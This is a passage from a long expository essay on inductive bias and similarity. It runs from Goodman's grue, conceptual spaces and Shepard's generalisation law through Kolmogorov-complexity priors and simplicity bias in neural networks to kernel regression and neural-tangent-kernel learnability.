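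The same proposal may also misjudge how alike shapes are. Suppose one triangle has sides of 1, 1 and 1 metres, a second has sides of 1, 1 and 1.01 metres, and a third has sides of 1, 1 and 1.1 metres. Being equilateral is a very natural property, and it separates the first triangle from the second. No comparably natural property separates the second from the third. The first two may therefore come out less alike than the last two, even though the first two differ by one centimetre in one side and the last two differ by nine.

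### Similarity as distance

We can easily compare the triangles by treating them as points in a space whose coordinates are their side lengths. The first two are 0.01 apart and the last two 0.09. Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist, proposed in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) that people represent things this way. A colour, for instance, is a point in a space with dimensions for hue, brightness and saturation, and two colours are similar if their points are close together. Gärdenfors rejected defining similarity by counting shared properties. In a passage Blumson quotes, he says that even counting only natural properties would not help, because there are still too many.

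For Gärdenfors, a natural property is a *convex* region of such a space, meaning one that contains every point between any two of its points. Assuming convexity is a substantial inductive bias. A papaya buyer who assumes that tasty fruit form a convex region, and finds that fruit of the same colour with softness 3 and softness 7 are tasty, must conclude that fruit of that colour with softness 5 are tasty too. The rectangles that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggested for papayas are all convex.

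Convex regions also arise if someone remembers one typical example of each colour and gives any new shade the name of the closest example. In ordinary geometry, the shades closer to one example than to another all lie on one side of a straight boundary halfway between the two, and so form a convex region. Each colour name covers the shades closer to its own example than to each of the other examples, which is the overlap of several such regions. An overlap of convex regions is always convex, so the region each name covers is convex too.

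This seems to deal with grue. Suppose we plot objects by hue, with values below 5 counting as green and values above 5 as blue, and by the year someone first examines them, counted from the date in the definition. An object with hue 2 examined 10 years before the date and an object with hue 10 examined 2 years after it are both grue. Halfway between them is an object with hue 6 examined 4 years before the date, which is blue and therefore bleen. Grue is therefore not convex, whereas green is, because it covers everything on one side of a straight line.

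But we chose hue as an axis. Suppose we replace it with an axis that equals the hue before the date and 10 minus the hue from the date onwards. Grue things now lie on one side of a straight line, and green things fall into two opposite corners. Convexity therefore distinguishes green from grue only once the dimensions are fixed, and Gärdenfors, like Quine, relies partly on innate perception to fix them.

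Assuming the dimensions is still assuming much less than the weights. Placing a thousand objects in a three-dimensional space takes 3,000 numbers, whereas there are 2^1000 predicates to weight. It also matters that Gärdenfors measures distances instead of counting the convex regions that two things share. Blumson reports a proof, in another paper, that selecting properties along Gärdenfors's lines does not overcome the problems with Armstrong's selection.

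### Shepard's law of generalisation

Distance alone does not determine how far a label should carry over from one point to another. In "Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science" (1987), the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that the probability that a person or animal extends a response from one stimulus to another falls exponentially with the distance between them in a psychological space. He supported this with data from people and pigeons on stimuli including colours and speech sounds. He inferred the distances from only the order of the responses, placing stimuli closer together if subjects generalised between them more readily. Because that order does not determine the shape of the curve, the exponential shape was a finding rather than an assumption.

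Shepard also offered an explanation. An animal that becomes ill after eating a berry can suppose that the berry belongs to a connected region, in the space of possible berries, where everything causes illness. It does not know the region's size or boundaries, so it should avoid another berry to the extent that a region containing the first is likely to contain the second.

The calculation is short if there is only one dimension. Suppose that regions are intervals, that their positions are spread evenly, and that intervals of length s have a prior density proportional to e^(−λs), so that longer ones are rarer. An interval of length s can be placed to contain a given point in a range of positions of width s. It can be placed to contain two points at distance d in a range of width s − d, provided s is greater than d. Adding up over all lengths gives a total proportional to 1/λ² for the first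 and e^(−λd)/λ² for the second. The probability that the second point is in the region, given that the first is, equals the ratio of these totals:

e^(−λd).

Shepard found that other assumptions about region sizes often gave nearly exponential curves, so the law does not depend on getting this prior exactly right.

His regions are predicates, and the prior density plays much the same role as Blumson's weights. It even favours specific predicates over general ones, since an interval always has a higher density than any longer interval that contains it. But only ranges of intervals have positive weight, so we integrate instead of adding, and the totals stay finite. If λ is 0.5 per kilogram, something learned about the 2-kilogram weight carries over to the 3-kilogram weight with probability 0.61 and to the 10-kilogram weight with probability 0.02. Blumson wanted this ordering. He measures resemblance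 with a slightly different ratio, dividing by the weight of the properties that either object has, but that ratio also stays finite and gives the same ordering.

This seems to be a better solution to the problem of masses than choosing a few special ranges. Changing kilograms to grams only rescales λ, so the result doesn't depend on units, but it does depend on the choice of scale. If equal differences in kilograms count as equal distances, 10 and 13 kilograms are three times as far apart as 2 and 3. If equal ratios do, 10 and 13 are the closer pair. Shepard's explanation also assumes that things with the same consequences form connected regions. He thought that evolution had shaped the psychological space to make this roughly true, so his account has the same difficulty as Quine's. On the axis that makes grue convex, his calculation would lead an animal to generalise in terms of grue.

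### Importance to us and naturalness in the world

Blumson leaves open whether the weights measure how important properties are to us, as Goodman thought, or how natural they are in Lewis's sense. He compares this question with one about probability, where people accept the same rules whether they take probabilities to be degrees of belief or physical chances.

The choice matters when importance and naturalness lead to different groupings. A diamond looks much more like cut glass than like the graphite in a pencil, and someone choosing a ring may care only about looks. But diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, so someone who wants to know what they turn into when they burn should group them together. Colour matters a good deal to animals looking for fruit, but it isn't one of the fundamental properties in physics.

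Importance depends on more than taste. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, observes that facts about nature may make a class relevant to a person's purposes. People sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous because they want to stay alive, but they cannot choose which mushrooms are poisonous. Natural selection also ties importance to nature, since animals whose sense of what matters badly misrepresents their surroundings tend to leave fewer descendants. Hubálek (2025) begins a discussion of Quine with a note that calls natural selection a "great solvent" that dissolves realism and idealism into each other. That may go too far, because selection can make an animal sensitive to a natural property that affects its survival but does not favour sensitivity to the others.

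Shamik Dasgupta asks why anyone should care about naturalness. He invents a rival ranking, "graturalness", that places grue above green. If a defender of Lewis says that natural properties matter because they make things similar, Dasgupta replies that "gratural" properties make things "grimilar", and asks why similarity is better than grimilarity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is doubtful that any claim about what is valuable for its own sake could meet this demand for explanation. A learner has a more practical reason to prefer natural properties if they lead to more accurate predictions. But inferring from their past record that they will also do so in unobserved cases requires another induction.

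If very different learners agreed on which properties are natural, that would be some evidence that naturalness is not just a human preference. Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne suggest that if there are intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, they are far more likely to have a word for triangles than for figures with three to five sides of roughly similar length. We would have little reason to expect this if naturalness depended only on importance to humans. Agreement would not be conclusive, however, because learners might share a preference that has nothing to do with the deep structure of the world, for example because they had to solve similar practical problems.

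Dorr and Hawthorne also question whether one ranking of properties can do everything that philosophers have wanted from naturalness. Fundamental physical properties are supposed to be the most natural, yet Blumson notes that ordinary objects do not typically resemble each other in those respects. Brian Weatherson makes a similar point about induction. Being an electron is much more natural than being green. But he argues that finding equal masses in a sample of electrons would not by itself strongly support the claim that all electrons have that mass. We would also need evidence that electrons are a natural kind. People can project green, the less natural property, without knowing any physics.

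## Simplicity as a general-purpose prior

Lewis ranked most properties by the length of their definitions. Algorithmic information theory instead uses the length of computer programs, so it at first seems not to need a list of natural properties. Some researchers have proposed using a prior based on this theory for every subject. The prior gives a function more weight the shorter the program that computes it.

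### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a chosen reference machine. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the example of a string of a million 1s, which is fully described by the phrase "one million ones". A record of a million coin tosses would probably need a program of about a million bits. A target function on a finite list of inputs can also be written as a string by listing its labels in order. The program that prints the labels may read the inputs, so a function that returns the last bit of each input is simple even if the list of inputs is long and irregular.

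Few strings are simple, because there are few short programs. There are two programs of one bit, four of two bits and so on, so fewer than 2^(k+1) programs have k bits or fewer, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than 2^81 of the 2^100 ways to label the numbers from 1 to 100 have a program of 80 bits or fewer, which is less than one in 500,000. The uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorem is therefore almost entirely over labellings with no pattern that a program could exploit.

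The *universal prior* gives a function f a weight of about 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is its complexity. These weights must not add up to more than 1, so we allow only programs that are not the beginning of any other program. If we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of writing a particular k-bit program is 2^(−k). No sequence of tosses can begin with two different programs, so the chances add up to at most 1. Ray Solomonoff, who introduced the prior in 1964, counted every program that produces a given output, not just the shortest, but Lattimore and Hutter note that this almost always makes very little difference.

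This prior breaks Mitchell's tie. In the 1-to-100 problem, the odd-even rule has a rival that matches it up to six and gives TRUE for every number after that. A description of the rival has to include where the change happens. If that takes ten more bits, the rival starts with about a thousandth of the odd-even rule's weight. Both rules fit the six examples, so the examples don't change this ratio.

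The simplicity prior also makes the PAC-Bayes bound depend on program length, because ln(1/P(h)) becomes K(h) × ln 2. If a 100-bit rule fits 10,000 independent examples, the bound limits its error to 0.74 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence.

### A free lunch that nobody can compute

Under the universal prior, learners no longer all have the same expected error. Lattimore and Hutter proved this for a domain in which all but k inputs are in the training set. If every training label is 1, their learner predicts 1 for the remaining inputs too. The weight of the function that is 1 everywhere stays above a fixed positive bound as the domain grows, because its program hardly gets longer. Programs for the other 2^k − 1 functions that fit these labels must specify where the exceptions are, so the weight of those functions shrinks towards zero. For any other training labels, the learner predicts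 all 0s or all 1s for the remaining inputs, whichever has an average error of at most one half. Its overall expected error is therefore below one half.

Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny. Some uneven priors give no advantage at all. For example, a prior under which the labels of the training inputs are fixed and every other label is decided by a fair coin toss is far from uniform, but all learners still do equally well on average on the unseen inputs.

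They also proved an error bound for a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its training data. If the training inputs are a small random part of a large domain, the learner's error on the rest is less than about twice the complexity of the target function divided by the number of training examples. For a 100-bit target and 10,000 examples, the bound is 2 per cent. This leaves out some constants, which they estimate at around 100 to 500 bits each.

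The training inputs have to be random. In one of their examples, the inputs are the sixteen four-bit strings, and each is labelled with its first bit. If the training set is the first eight strings in numerical order, all its labels are 0, and the simplest function that fits is probably 0 everywhere. The learner is then wrong about all eight remaining strings, even though the target is very simple. If the training strings had been chosen by coin toss, the learner would very likely have found the right rule.

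No computer can carry out this method, because no program computes Kolmogorov complexity. If one did, we could write a slightly longer program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity is above a million bits. If this second program were 10,000 bits long, it would describe in 10,000 bits a string that has no description shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. We can only find upper limits on a string's complexity, for example by compressing the string and adding the length of the program that unpacks it. Lattimore and Hutter suggest using ordinary compression software as a stand-in. The result depends on which patterns that software can detect, so any practical version of the prior has a narrower bias than the ideal one.

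### The choice of reference machine

Lattimore and Hutter call their bias universal because it does not favour one kind of structured problem over another. But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it.

Suppose machines U and V can each compute anything that a computer can. Then U can run an interpreter, a program that makes it behave like V. If the interpreter is c bits long, every string with a k-bit program on V has a program of at most k + c bits on U. The constant c is the same for all strings, so theorists usually pick a reference machine arbitrarily and ignore the difference. But the difference can be large when we turn complexities into weights. With a 300-bit interpreter, a function's weight could differ between the two machines by a factor of 2^300, or about 10^90.

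Enough feedback makes up for this. Suppose a learner predicts labels one at a time, sees the correct label after each prediction, and always chooses the label with more weight behind it. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The target's weight of 2^(−K) is never eliminated, so the learner makes at most K mistakes, however long it continues. Switching machines adds at most c to this limit. However, Lattimore and Hutter point out that a limit on the total number of errors doesn't determine when they happen.

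Grue shows why that matters. In a language with words for green and blue, the rule that all emeralds are green might take 20 bits to state, and the rule that they are all grue might take 50. In a language with words for grue and bleen, the lengths are reversed. A learner using the first language starts with about a billion times as much weight on green as on grue, and one using the second starts with the opposite ratio. Every emerald examined before the date fits both rules, so even a million of them would not change either ratio. The second learner will probably be wrong about the first emerald after the date, though it will make at most 50 mistakes in total.

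More data therefore reduce the effect of the language only if they distinguish between the rules on which the languages disagree, and small training sets often do not. For the sixteen four-bit strings, Lattimore and Hutter admit that the choice of machine can matter a lot, and they expect such quirks to disappear for "natural" machines once there are more than a thousand strings. A machine with grue as a basic instruction is presumably not natural in their sense. We cannot rule it out by demanding the simplest machine, because measuring the simplicity of machines also requires a machine. So someone using the universal prior still has to choose the basic instructions of a language, though these form a much shorter list than the favoured predicates they replace.

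### Compressible data and trained networks

The benefit of preferring short programs also depends on whether short programs can describe real targets. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argued that they usually can, and that neural networks share this preference.

They began with a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. It measures a classifier's *cross-entropy*, the average of ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Guessing evenly among C labels gives ln C. If someone assigns labels to n inputs uniformly at random, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier q has a cross-entropy on these data of at least

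ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(q) + 2 log₂ K(q) + log₂(1/δ) + c),

where c is a constant that depends on the language. The proof turns prediction into compression. Anyone who has the classifier can encode a label in about log₂(1/p) bits, so the classifier and the encoded labels together describe the data. Random labels almost never have a short description, so either the predictions are poor or the classifier is long. For 100,000 random labels of two kinds, a classifier with a 10,000-bit program cannot get much below 0.62, where guessing gets 0.69.

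Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one also covers the training data. A classifier can fit random labels only by storing them, so when a network much smaller than its data set fits the labels, Goldblum and colleagues can reject the idea that the labels were random. They did so for image collections and for most of the tabular data sets they tried. Inputs are compressible too. Ordinary compression software reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but after Goldblum and colleagues shuffled its contents at random, the software reduced it only to 837 megabytes.

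Their most surprising experiment used a small convolutional network, which is designed for images, where nearby pixels usually belong together. They gave it tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, with one pixel for each column. The network predicted well even though it means nothing for two columns to be neighbours in such a picture. A bound based on the network's compressed size came close to its actual test error, so they attributed nearly all of its success to simplicity. This is good evidence that very different tables contain structure that one general bias can use. It is weaker evidence about the solutions networks reach in ordinary training, because some of the simplicity came from the method, which restricted training to between 250 and 2,000 adjustable directions and then rounded the results.

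In another experiment, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned probabilities to number sequences produced by short arithmetic expressions. The expression (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The average probability fell roughly exponentially as the shortest expression for a sequence grew longer, and larger versions of the model favoured sequences with short expressions more strongly. But GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of human text, so it could have learned this preference from that text.

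To separate the two sources, they generated 100,000 strings of a hundred bits from GPT-2, an earlier model, before and after training. They measured each string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Uniformly random strings had an average complexity of 98.36.

| Size of GPT-2 | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
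| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

Goldblum and colleagues emphasise that even the untrained models differ from chance, and the number of strings is large enough to leave no doubt about this. But the difference is about a third of a bit, compared with 38 to 52 bits after training. By this measure, nearly all of the preference for simplicity came from earlier data rather than the architecture. The measure is crude, though, because it counts ninety-nine 0s followed by a single 1 as maximally complex. An untrained model could therefore favour many kinds of simple string without affecting the average much.

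### The prior of an untrained network

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured which functions untrained networks tend to compute. Their inputs were the 128 possible strings of seven bits, so there are 2^128 functions (about 3 × 10^38) that give each string a binary label. They set the connection strengths of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of each function under this sampling is the network's prior before training, which depends on the architecture and the distribution of starting strengths. They estimated each function's complexity with a compression measure that counts how many new patterns appear in its list of 128 labels.

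Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had already reported in 2018 that this kind of prior falls exponentially with complexity. But they could not vary the bias much, so some other property might have explained why the networks generalised. Mingard and colleagues could vary it because they used tanh units, whose response levels off for large inputs. If the initial weights of such a network have a small spread, it is in an *ordered* regime, where similar inputs become more similar from layer to layer; a large spread puts it in a *chaotic* regime, where small differences grow. Mingard and colleagues compared a spread of 1 with a spread of 8, which is deep in the chaotic regime.

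In the chaotic network, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Yet the network usually computed complex functions, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each has a weight of 2^(−K), the two cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. This was roughly the result for the spread of 1. If the weight instead falls a little more slowly, as 2^(−0.8K), the functions of complexity 120 together have about a million times as much weight as those of complexity 20. A bias towards simplicity therefore has to be nearly as steep as the universal prior to have much effect.

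They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made errors on those inputs. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one uniformly gets half of the other labels wrong on average. On simple targets, the network with the steeper prior made far fewer errors than the chaotic one. On very complex targets, both did badly, as the no-free-lunch theorem leads us to expect, since most targets are very complex.

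Mingard and colleagues also tried to predict what training would find by multiplying the prior by the likelihood, as a Bayesian would. The likelihood is the chance that a function fits the whole training set. A function with an error rate of 10 per cent has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 random examples. At each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions and multiplied it by the prior for that level. The product matched the main features of what gradient descent found over a thousand runs, for three targets and several sizes of training set. Using one function or fifty instead of five changed little.

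In this small setting, most of the preference for simplicity comes from the architecture and starting strengths, and the optimiser adds little. The match is in how complex the learned functions are, not in which particular functions the network learns. The team could not calculate the likelihoods for images, but larger starting strengths also led to worse generalisation on handwritten digits and small photographs. They suspect that models such as GPT-4 owe much of their success to further biases from the optimiser.

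*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes that if simple functions occupy a large share of the possible parameter settings, a few random draws of the parameters could be enough to fit training data from a simple target, without gradient descent. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that a common part of the training objective, keeping connection strengths small, is already a very strong prior for short programs.

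### Tasks that need complex functions

Other experiments suggest that the bias depends on details of the network's design. Each unit in a network applies an *activation function* to the weighted sum of its inputs. The most common one, the ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Damien Teney and his co-authors found that the preference for simplicity in untrained networks depends on ReLUs and two other common components, residual connections and layer normalisation. They could weaken the preference by using other activation functions and remove it by setting up the network differently.

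Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, then asked which activation function suits each task. They represented the function by about fifty adjustable points and used two nested loops. The inner loop trained a fresh network with the function fixed, and the outer loop changed the function to improve performance on held-out data. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output goes up and down along straight lines between training inputs.

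For recognising images, the search gained almost nothing. When it started from a ReLU, it ended with a smooth variant very close to one that engineers already use. Teney and colleagues think that researchers arrived at ReLUs by trial and error on image tasks, so the good match is no accident. (*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) argues that even image tasks differ in how the bias affects them.)

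But when the networks had to estimate a digit's value as a number, instead of choosing one of ten classes, the learned activation functions did clearly better, and the more accurate networks were also more complex. On sixteen tables of real data, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds, but networks with learned activation functions did about as well as the trees. The best level of complexity varied between tables, and for some, ReLUs were already close to ideal.

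This is compatible with the success of Goldblum's image network on tables, because the two results concern different questions. Mingard and colleagues distinguish between why a flexible network generalises at all and how to make it generalise better. A network with a general preference for simplicity can do far better than guessing and still do worse than a method whose bias fits the task more closely.

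The clearest gains came on arithmetic. For addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation function converged about ten times as fast as ReLU networks, although some of them got worse again with longer training. The learned function looked like a sine wave. Addition modulo 27 is very simple by Kolmogorov's standard, since a one-line program can compute it, and it counts as complex only by a measure that penalises outputs for going up and down. The ReLU networks were biased towards smooth functions, which is different from a bias towards short programs. The activation function is in effect part of the network's reference language, and a language that includes wave functions can describe repeating patterns more briefly.

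The same applies to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. According to *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026), earlier work found that they favour simple functions more strongly than LSTMs, an older design, and that they favour functions of low *sensitivity*, whose output rarely changes when one part of the input does. Although a very short program can compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd, parity has the highest possible sensitivity because flipping any bit changes the answer.

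*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a strict version of this for untrained transformers. For long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer always has some input at which changing any single bit leaves the output the same. FIRST, the function that returns the first bit, has no such input, so the paper predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn it. Lattimore and Hutter used this function as their example of a simple problem. The prediction assumes that training resembles Bayesian updating from the initial prior. Mingard and colleagues found this to be roughly right for much smaller networks of another kind.

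A strong bias can also make a transformer settle too quickly on a simple pattern. A 2026 study constructed noisy data sets from which transformers fail to learn, and attributed the failure to the transformers' extreme simplicity bias. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) builds on that study.

### One bias for many problems

A single learner can cover a wider range of problems if it combines flexibility with a mild preference for simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues demonstrated this with two image classifiers. The smaller one was about 94 per cent accurate on a small collection of photographs with ten classes and 70 per cent accurate on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The larger one scored 72 and 81 per cent. The researchers added the two networks' outputs, with a penalty on using the larger network, and the combination scored 94 and 81 per cent. But on a third collection, it was about three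 points less accurate than the smaller network alone.

Teney and colleagues found something similar for arithmetic. A single activation function trained on 22 tasks at once averaged 61.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 54.0 per cent for functions trained on a single task and 19.9 per cent for ReLUs. A broad bias therefore need not perform worse on average than specialised ones, although the bias that suited arithmetic differed from the one that suited photographs.

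In principle, a learner can have both. Suppose it divides its initial weight equally among a thousand reference languages. Any function then keeps at least a thousandth of the weight it would have in the language that suits it best, which is equivalent to adding at most ten bits to its program. With 10,000 examples, ten bits raise the PAC-Bayes bound by less than a tenth of a percentage point. One prior can therefore serve many domains with only a slightly looser bound, provided that at least one of its languages describes each domain briefly and the learner can actually find the short description.

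Mixing languages helps much less when the candidates fit the training data equally well. Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, where either half was enough to predict the label. The ReLU networks relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A different activation function shifted them towards the photograph, but finding it required extra examples in which only the photograph predicted the label. With long enough training, the networks still went back to relying mainly on the digit.

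An earlier proposal, *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, recommended distrusting simple solutions to problems that engineers had failed to solve for decades, because such solutions probably rely on superficial features. Its method used a small network to detect these features, on the assumption that anything such a limited network can learn is likely to be a shortcut. This rule is sensible for recognising objects in photographs but would be a bad one for adding numbers, where the shortest program that fits the data is usually the right one.

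## The similarity measure inside a trained network

A preference for short programs or smooth functions applies to whole functions and only indirectly determines which inputs a network treats as alike. Similarity is easier to see in learners that predict by adding up the training labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new input. Extremely wide neural networks predict this way. Networks of ordinary size do something related, but their similarity scores change during training.

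### Kernel regression

A *kernel* is a function K(x, x′) that gives each pair of inputs a similarity score. Suppose someone has tasted several papayas and recorded +1 for each tasty one and −1 for each bad one. To predict how a new papaya tastes, she could multiply each recorded label by that papaya's similarity to the new one and add up the results. *Kernel regression* does this, but also corrects for similarity among the tasted papayas, so that two nearly identical ones don't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

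Suppose she has tasted three papayas. A and B were tasty, and their similarity to each other is 0.8. C was bad and has a similarity of 0 to both. Every papaya has a similarity of 1 to itself, and the new one has a similarity of 0.6 to all three. Adding the similarities to the tasty papayas and subtracting the similarity to the bad one gives 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6, which favours "tasty". The correction reduces the weights of A and B to 0.33 each, because they provide largely the same information, and leaves C's weight at 0.6. The prediction falls to 0.07, which is close to undecided.

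Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, write the general rule as

f̂(x) = k (K + δI)⁻¹ y.

Here y lists the training labels, k lists the similarities between x and the training inputs, and K is the table of similarities among the training inputs. Multiplying by the inverse of K makes the correction. The term δI adds δ to each training input's similarity to itself, which is a form of *regularisation*. If δ is 0, the rule reproduces every training label exactly, and a very large δ pulls all predictions towards 0.

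A table of scores is a kernel only if we could get each score by describing the two inputs as lists of features, multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the products. *Similarity, kernels, and the fundamental constraints on cognition* (Shahbazi, Raizada and Edelman, 2016) gives the example of sorting rectangles by area when we know only their length and width. We could list the squared length, the squared width, and √2 times the area. For a 2-by-3 and a 1-by-4 rectangle, the products add up to 4 + 144 + 48 = 196. But (2 × 1 + 3 × 4)² is also 196, so we can get the score without computing the features. This shortcut, the *kernel trick*, works even for infinitely long lists, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out.

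### Why very wide networks have a fixed kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that training by gradient descent involves a kernel whether or not anyone chose one. Suppose a network's output at a training input x′ is too low. Gradient descent changes each connection strength in proportion to how much that strength affects the output at x′. These changes also affect the output at other inputs. If the strengths that raise the output at x′ also raise it at x, the correction carries over to x. The *neural tangent kernel* measures how much carries over:

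Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θ) × (∂f(x′)/∂θ),

where f is the network's output and the sum runs over every connection strength θ.

This kernel normally changes during training, because the effect of each connection strength depends on the others. Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. The wider the layers, the less each unit's response has to change to fit the data, because the small changes add up. In the same limit, the kernel does not depend on the random draw of the starting strengths, only on their spread, the network's depth and its activation function.

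*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains that when the kernel is constant, we can solve exactly for the course of training and connect deep networks to kernel regression. If an infinitely wide network trains on squared error until it fits the data, its predictions, averaged over random initial weights, match those of unregularised kernel regression with that kernel, Θ. The architecture and initial weights therefore fix the network's whole similarity measure before training begins.

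### Eigenvalues as weights on shared properties

A theorem by James Mercer from 1909 splits any kernel into simpler parts:

K(x, x′) = Σ λᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x′).

The functions φᵢ are the kernel's *eigenfunctions*, or modes, and the nonnegative numbers λᵢ are its *eigenvalues*. The modes are orthonormal, meaning the product of two different modes averages to 0 over the inputs and the square of each mode averages to 1.

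We can again use the eight kinds of oatmeal bowl, this time writing each feature as +1 or −1. If a kernel depends only on how many features two bowls share, we can choose eight modes that take only the values +1 and −1. Three are the features themselves (hot, bright and odourless). Three more are products of two features. For example, the product of hot and bright is +1 when a bowl has both features or neither. The last two are the constant +1 and the product of all three features. Any function of the eight bowls is a weighted sum of these modes.

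The kernel computes the similarity of two bowls by adding the eigenvalues of the modes on which they agree and subtracting the eigenvalues of the modes on which they disagree. Suppose the three features each have an eigenvalue of 10 and the other five modes each have an eigenvalue of 1. A bowl then scores 35 with itself, 9 with a bowl that differs in one feature, −9 with one that differs in two, and −27 with one that differs in all three.

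If all eight eigenvalues are 1, a bowl scores 8 with itself and 0 with every other bowl, so all pairs of different bowls are tied. Watanabe's count also ties them, because any two different bowls agree on exactly half of all predicates. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* includes a temperature setting. At low temperature the shortest program dominates, and at high temperature all predicates count almost equally, so the pairs are again almost tied.

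*Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (2016) comes close to this reading. It decomposes a table of similarities into features and a weight for each feature, and relates the result to Amos Tversky's feature-based model of similarity. The comparison with Watanabe's predicates and Blumson's weights is based only on the arithmetic above, not on the paper.

The comparison is imperfect. Blumson divides the weight of the properties two things share by the weight of all the properties either has, and a kernel involves no such division. He also allows a property and its negation to have different weights, as Quine's treatment of the ravens requires. Reversing the sign of an eigenfunction leaves the kernel unchanged, so on this reading "black" and "not black" must have equal weight.

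A kernel needs far fewer weights than a weighting of the predicates does, since a kernel over a hundred kinds of thing has at most a hundred modes. Many different weightings of the predicates produce the same kernel, so a table of similarities does not determine the predicate weights. This does not matter for kernel regression, which makes the same predictions for all of those weightings.

Kernels lose information for the same reason. With the three envelopes from earlier, every pair scores 0, so kernel regression predicts 0 for the third envelope after two are opened, even though those two determine the third. Shahbazi and colleagues, following Shepard, call similarity the only principled basis for generalisation. The envelopes are a small counterexample to this view if similarity means a score for each pair.

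### A fixed budget of learnability

Simon and colleagues study how well kernel regression learns each possible target function. They scale the target f so that its square averages 1, train on its labels to get a predictor f̂, and define the target's *learnability* as the average of f(x) × f̂(x) over all inputs. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting 0 everywhere gives 0. They prove that without regularisation, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthonormal functions add up to exactly n, the number of training examples. With regularisation, the total is smaller.

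The proof is short for a finite set of equally likely inputs. Kernel regression is linear, meaning that each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that do not depend on the labels. By a standard result in linear algebra, the total learnability then equals the sum, over all inputs, of the weight that each input's own label has in its prediction. This weight is 1 for a training input, because the learned rule reproduces its label, and 0 for an unseen input, because its label was not used in training, so the total is n, the number of training inputs, for every kernel.

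Simon and colleagues regard this as a stronger version of Wolpert's theorem, because it averages over a basis instead of every possible function. For the oatmeal, that is eight functions instead of 256. They also estimate how the modes share the budget. The learnability of mode i is about

λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ),

where κ is the same for every mode. Without regularisation, κ takes whatever value makes the learnabilities add up to n. This formula is an approximation, unlike the law itself. Its derivation replaces the kernel's features with independent Gaussian ones, but it agreed well with experiments on both kernels and finite networks.

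Suppose a learner has tasted four of the eight bowls.

| Eigenvalues | κ | Learnability of each feature | Learnability of each other mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight equal 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 for the features, 1 for the other five | 2.23 | 0.82 | 0.31 |

With equal eigenvalues, a learnability of 0.5 means the learner has only memorised the four bowls it has tasted and predicts 0 for the rest. With unequal eigenvalues, it learns the three features better and everything else worse. The approximation is close even for a problem this small. An exact calculation over all 70 ways to choose four bowls gives average learnabilities of 0.84 for the features and 0.30 for the other modes.

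Favouring the wrong modes can be worse than favouring none. Averaged over the same 70 choices, the biased kernel's squared error over all eight bowls is 0.07 when the target is one of the features and 1.23 when it is one of the other modes. Always answering 0 would give an error of 1, and the unbiased kernel, whose eigenvalues are equal, has an error of 0.5. Simon and colleagues explain such cases as overfitting, in which the learner confidently mistakes the target for a mode it learns more easily. The budget does not fix the total squared error, which over the eight modes is about 6.4 for the biased kernel and 4 for the unbiased one. As with the oatmeal ratings, a cautious middle answer has an advantage under squared error.

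Eigenvalues also determine the order in which a very wide network learns the modes. Jacot and colleagues show that, for squared error, the error along a mode shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where λ is the mode's eigenvalue and t is training time. When the error along a mode with eigenvalue 10 has fallen by 90 per cent, the error along a mode with eigenvalue 1 has fallen by only 21 per cent. Stopping training early therefore favours modes with large eigenvalues, as does having few data.

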